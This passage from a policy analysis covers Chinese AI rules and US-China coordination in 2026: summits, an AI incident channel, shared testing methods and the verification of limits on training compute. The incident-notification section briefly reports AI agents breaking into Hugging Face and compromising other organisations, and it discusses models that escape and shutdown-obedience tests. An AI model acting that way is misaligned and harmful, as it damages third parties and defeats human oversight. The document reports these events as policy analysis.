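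| Any time | The final export list makes exporters submit tests of hacking ability | Up to 10%, or to "yes" if the duty covers published weights | Up to 40% |
| Any time | The revised internet regulation extends security assessments to dangerous abilities | Up to 15% or more, depending on its start date | Up to 45% |
| During 2027 | TC260's draft standard on risk grading includes tests of dangerous abilities | Up to 8% | Up to 50% |
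| During 2027 | The same draft grades only by use, scale and general intelligence | Down to 5% | Down to 25% |
| During 2027 | The first agent standards test whether an agent obeys a shutdown command | Little change | Up to 45% |
| September 2027 | The next Framework sets pass marks for frontier risks | Too late for 2027; raises 2028 | Up to 40%, if filing offices adopt them quickly |

A published draft with a testing duty would change the binding estimate more than anything else on the list. If one appeared at the end of March 2027, only the last two stages would remain, and the estimate would rise to 0.50 × 0.70, or 35 percent. If the same draft appeared at the end of June, the estimate would be only about 18 percent, because most past rules took longer after the draft stage than the time that would be left before the deadline.

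For forecasting frontier safety rules, TC260's lists of standards deserve more attention than the legislative plans. Earlier plans promised an AI law, but no bill followed. Draft standards contain tests, and developers who expect to file will start preparing for them before the standards are final.

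## What would this mean for international coordination?

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but neither government has publicly accepted a limit on what its developers may train or release. If China remains unlikely to impose binding duties on frontier developers before 2028, its negotiators will have little domestic law to offer in a bargain. They can offer filing tests, standards and informal instructions to developers, all of which officials can change fairly quickly.

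### The summits of 2026

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI before, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a second round of talks was never put on the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025.

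The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a narrower aim to CNBC, a protocol of best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This aim suited both sides, since neither would have to restrain its own army or intelligence services.

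Washington seems to have taken the initiative. In ChinaTalk's discussion that month, Sheehan thought the American side had pushed AI safety onto the agenda. Gewirtz recalled that Beijing had given the Biden administration a "cold shoulder" on the subject until it saw little downside in talking. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

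In September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for the eighth round of trade consultations between their countries. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI there. It was the first under Trump but not the first ever, as *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) had noted in July. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents related to national security.

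Accounts of what the Washington summit achieved differ. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he would stand by his opposition to guardrails, and contrasted it with Xi's call that day for lasting human control. This early coverage suggested that nothing new had happened. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House released its fact sheet late the following night. By Saturday both governments had confirmed the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

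Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets it beside the Chinese one:

| Subject | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
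| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one | The same |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence" instead of AI, but the Chinese government kept the older term. More importantly, the fact sheet does not define "incident", as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

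The official texts support a reading between the two accounts. The channel was new, although the two sides had only agreed to create it. The leaders had already agreed on the dialogue in May. The AI item in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) covers the dialogue and the channel but includes no limit on models.

In October, officials discussed making AI cooperation an outcome of the leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Two days before that meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

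Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall U.S.-China relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI. But BigGo is an aggregator, so its summary is weak evidence of a new commitment, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes the two leaders as far apart, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

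It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place separately. Yonhap had taken the promise to mean the Shenzhen meeting itself, but five days after the leaders met, Caixin still described the round as scheduled for November.

### China's wider diplomacy

China's main project outside these talks is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times (2026) counts 28, probably because it leaves out China. Beijing presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September against using safety as a pretext for denying countries technology.

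China prefers to negotiate global AI rules through the United Nations. On 28 September, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the new bilateral alert channel meant that China had adopted the narrower American approach. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. The United States rejects the UN route. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". The alert channel is compatible with both positions, which helps explain why it was the only new measure the two governments could agree on. Negotiations on a treaty limiting AI development would start with a dispute over where to hold them.

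The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit, is China's technical counterpart to bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. It was set up to represent China in international discussions and advise the government, without a mandate to test models itself. Foreign institutes can discuss methods with its members, but an agreement with the association would not bind the CAC.

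### Bargaining over rules that keep changing

Foreign partners have their best chance of influencing a Chinese rule or standard while it is still a draft. Private contacts may matter more than formal comments. If researchers at Shanghai AI Lab adopted a test they had discussed with foreign colleagues, the test could reach TC260 through the working group that the lab's head leads.

A draft is a poor basis for bargaining, though. The draft companion rules included a duty to report major safety risks, but the agencies dropped it from the final text less than four months later. A government that had offered China something in return for that duty would have lost what it bargained for. Final texts can also make the rules look looser than they are, as the Interim Measures did by seeming to let companies launch chatbots before filing.

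An agreement could require each side to give notice before it changes a relevant rule or standard, and to share evidence of how officials apply it. For example, the CAC could disclose how many models it sent back for more work and why.

Revisable rules also help coordination in one way, because TC260 could change a test to match an agreement without waiting for the legislature. American commitments would be provisional too. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) notes that the United States has no formal AI legislation and relies on a nominally voluntary pre-release review of models, which a later administration could drop.

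### Incident notification

To keep a promise to report incidents, the Chinese government would have to hear about them. It would need a binding rule on what developers must report, how fast and to whom, including incidents during training and internal tests. TC260's emergency guide is voluntary and was not written for models that escape. The government would also have to decide who passes a warning on. Trade officials handled the September talks, while the CAC supervises AI services, so a report could be delayed between them.

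After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations the same month. If the channel's definition covers only threats to national security, officials could argue that none of these incidents qualified. Yet escapes that do little harm are the most useful to share, because the other side can still check its own models for the same behaviour.

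Other governments cannot be sure that China has had no incidents just because it has reported none, but they can estimate what share of incidents it reports. Suppose that victims, security companies and foreign testers independently discover eight serious incidents involving Chinese models in a year, and China had given notice of four of them. If those eight are typical, China reports about half of its serious incidents, so ten notices in total would imply about 20 incidents. The true number would probably be higher, since outsiders seldom discover incidents that stay inside a laboratory.

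A channel can also fail when relations are at their worst. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Regular test messages between technical staff would at least show that someone answers. Lower-level officials may also find it easier than ministers to keep talking in a crisis.

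### Shared testing methods

Sheehan thinks the talks should focus on testing because Chinese models are capable enough for the quality of China's tests to matter to Americans. He proposes working-level conversations about how each country tests models for safety risks, with each still doing its own testing. In an opinion piece for Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the next round cover the related subject of what developers must do before they release a system.

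China would need a TC260 standard that includes a test for a dangerous ability, and filing offices that ask for the results. This is among the more likely Chinese frontier rules before 2028. Officials might also have to exempt some exchanges from export controls, because a good test of hacking ability resembles the technology for finding software flaws, which the commerce ministry wants to require export licenses for.

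China's open-weight models make this the easiest of the three agreements to verify. Once a developer publishes the weights, a foreign institute can run the same test on the same model. Suppose the developer reports that its model completed 12 percent of 200 hacking tasks, and the institute gets 30 percent. The standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so a gap of 18 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer may still have been honest, because a model often does better when testers give it better tools or more attempts. Both sides would therefore have to agree on the test procedure as well as the tasks. China would find it harder to check American results, since the strongest American models are closed.

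One objection is that learning how to test for an ability can help a developer build it. Sheehan concedes this but thinks the two countries can safely share relatively high-level information. They could compare how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and how experts grade the answers, while keeping the most dangerous biological questions secret. Secrecy would also stop developers from training their models on the test.

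### Limits on dangerous training or release

An agreement to limit training would need a much stronger Chinese rule than either of the other agreements would. China would need a statute, or at least binding measures, that covered models before anyone outside the company could use them. The Interim Measures do not cover models at that stage. Limits on release are closer to what the state can already do, since officials can tell a developer not to publish its weights.

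They are also easier to verify, because anyone can see whether a company has published a model. Private transfers and theft would be harder to detect.

Checking compliance with a limit on training would mean checking the hardware. An illustrative limit is 10^26 arithmetic operations per training run. According to Fudan University, Reuters reported in May that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that capacity. One company's full allotment would then provide 75,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^19 operations a second, enough to reach the limit in about 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days.

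Such a cluster would draw roughly 100 megawatts, so other governments could probably find it. But they could not tell from outside whether it was training a new model or serving customers, and a company could split the work across several sites. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so a fixed limit on computing would protect less each year. Inspectors would need access to records inside some of the most valuable laboratories in both countries. Trust is low even for ordinary chip sales. According to Fudan University, American rules that require chips to be tested in transit have increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. A monitoring device on a chip would raise the same fears.

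In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that governments cooperate on AI gradually. They would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. Because China and the United States have already renounced biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention, the ban would require little new Chinese law but would also add little restraint. The convention also has no inspection system that could be used to verify the ban. China and the United States started with the alert system instead, and have not announced any way to verify it.

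### Does Chinese regulation weaken the case for racing?

Many opponents of strict AI rules argue that China will not slow down, so a country that restrains its developers just gives China the lead. Trump wrote before the September summit that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

China's record is strong evidence that a country can regulate AI without losing an international race. Chinese models nearly caught up with American ones by some measures while officials were testing chatbots and removing AI products. Fudan University, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on the Arena benchmark in March 2026. The crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020 also suggests that China's leaders would not always put growth first. American developers may have more freedom to slow down than the racing argument implies. OpenAI's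 chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that his company had slowed development before and would do so again.

None of these Chinese rules is known to have slowed frontier training, since companies wait for filing after they have trained their models. China's foreign ministry has also dismissed an American proposal to slow down. Bessent argued that China is interested in guardrails because the United States is ahead. If he is right, China would lose its reason to negotiate if the United States slowed down first.

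A simple model with invented numbers shows when evidence about China should change a country's decision to slow down or race. Suppose a country gets 4 points if both sides slow down, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. If it thinks the other side will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing down is better only if p is above two thirds. China's chatbot rules might raise an American estimate of p from 10 to 20 percent, which would not change the decision, while a verified limit on training might. But if racing alone is worth 5 points, racing is better whatever China does.

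The dispute is therefore partly about how much the leader would gain. People who expect the leader to gain a decisive advantage will tend to choose the higher number. Gewirtz argued after Mythos that more capable models also make the countries that build them more vulnerable, which supports the lower one. China's record is a good reason to reject the claim that the United States cannot risk adopting any safety rules. It gives much less support to a unilateral pause, because nothing in it shows that China would follow.

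### Forecasts of an agreement

Several officials and analysts predicted in 2026 how far the two countries would get. Events have already overtaken most of these forecasts.

| Date | Forecast | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Bessent: "We're going to set up a protocol" on best practices | History: the September agreement covered a dialogue and a channel |
| May | Sheehan, in ChinaTalk: "very low expectations" for a grand bargain with a hotline | Hotline: history, agreed on paper in September. Bargain: still open |
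| 25 May | Fudan University: long-term prospects for cooperation "remain promising" | Open, with no date by which it could fail |
| 23 September | German Marshall Fund: expectations for AI progress at the summit "should be low" | History: the summit produced the channel and no limits |
| 23 October | The Star: AI cooperation "a potential deliverable" in Shenzhen | History: the reported "minimum guardrails" remain unconfirmed |

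None of these forecasts includes a probability. As illustrative estimates, there is a 30 percent chance that the two governments will publish criteria for using the incident channel by the end of 2027, a 20 percent chance that they will confirm an exchange on how to test for a frontier risk by then, and a 2 percent chance that they will sign a binding treaty limiting training or release. The last estimate is lower than the 6 percent chance of a binding Chinese testing requirement because a treaty would also need American consent.

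The first of these could be settled soon. Michelle Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. However, a consultant she interviewed thought it would be much easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chip controls.
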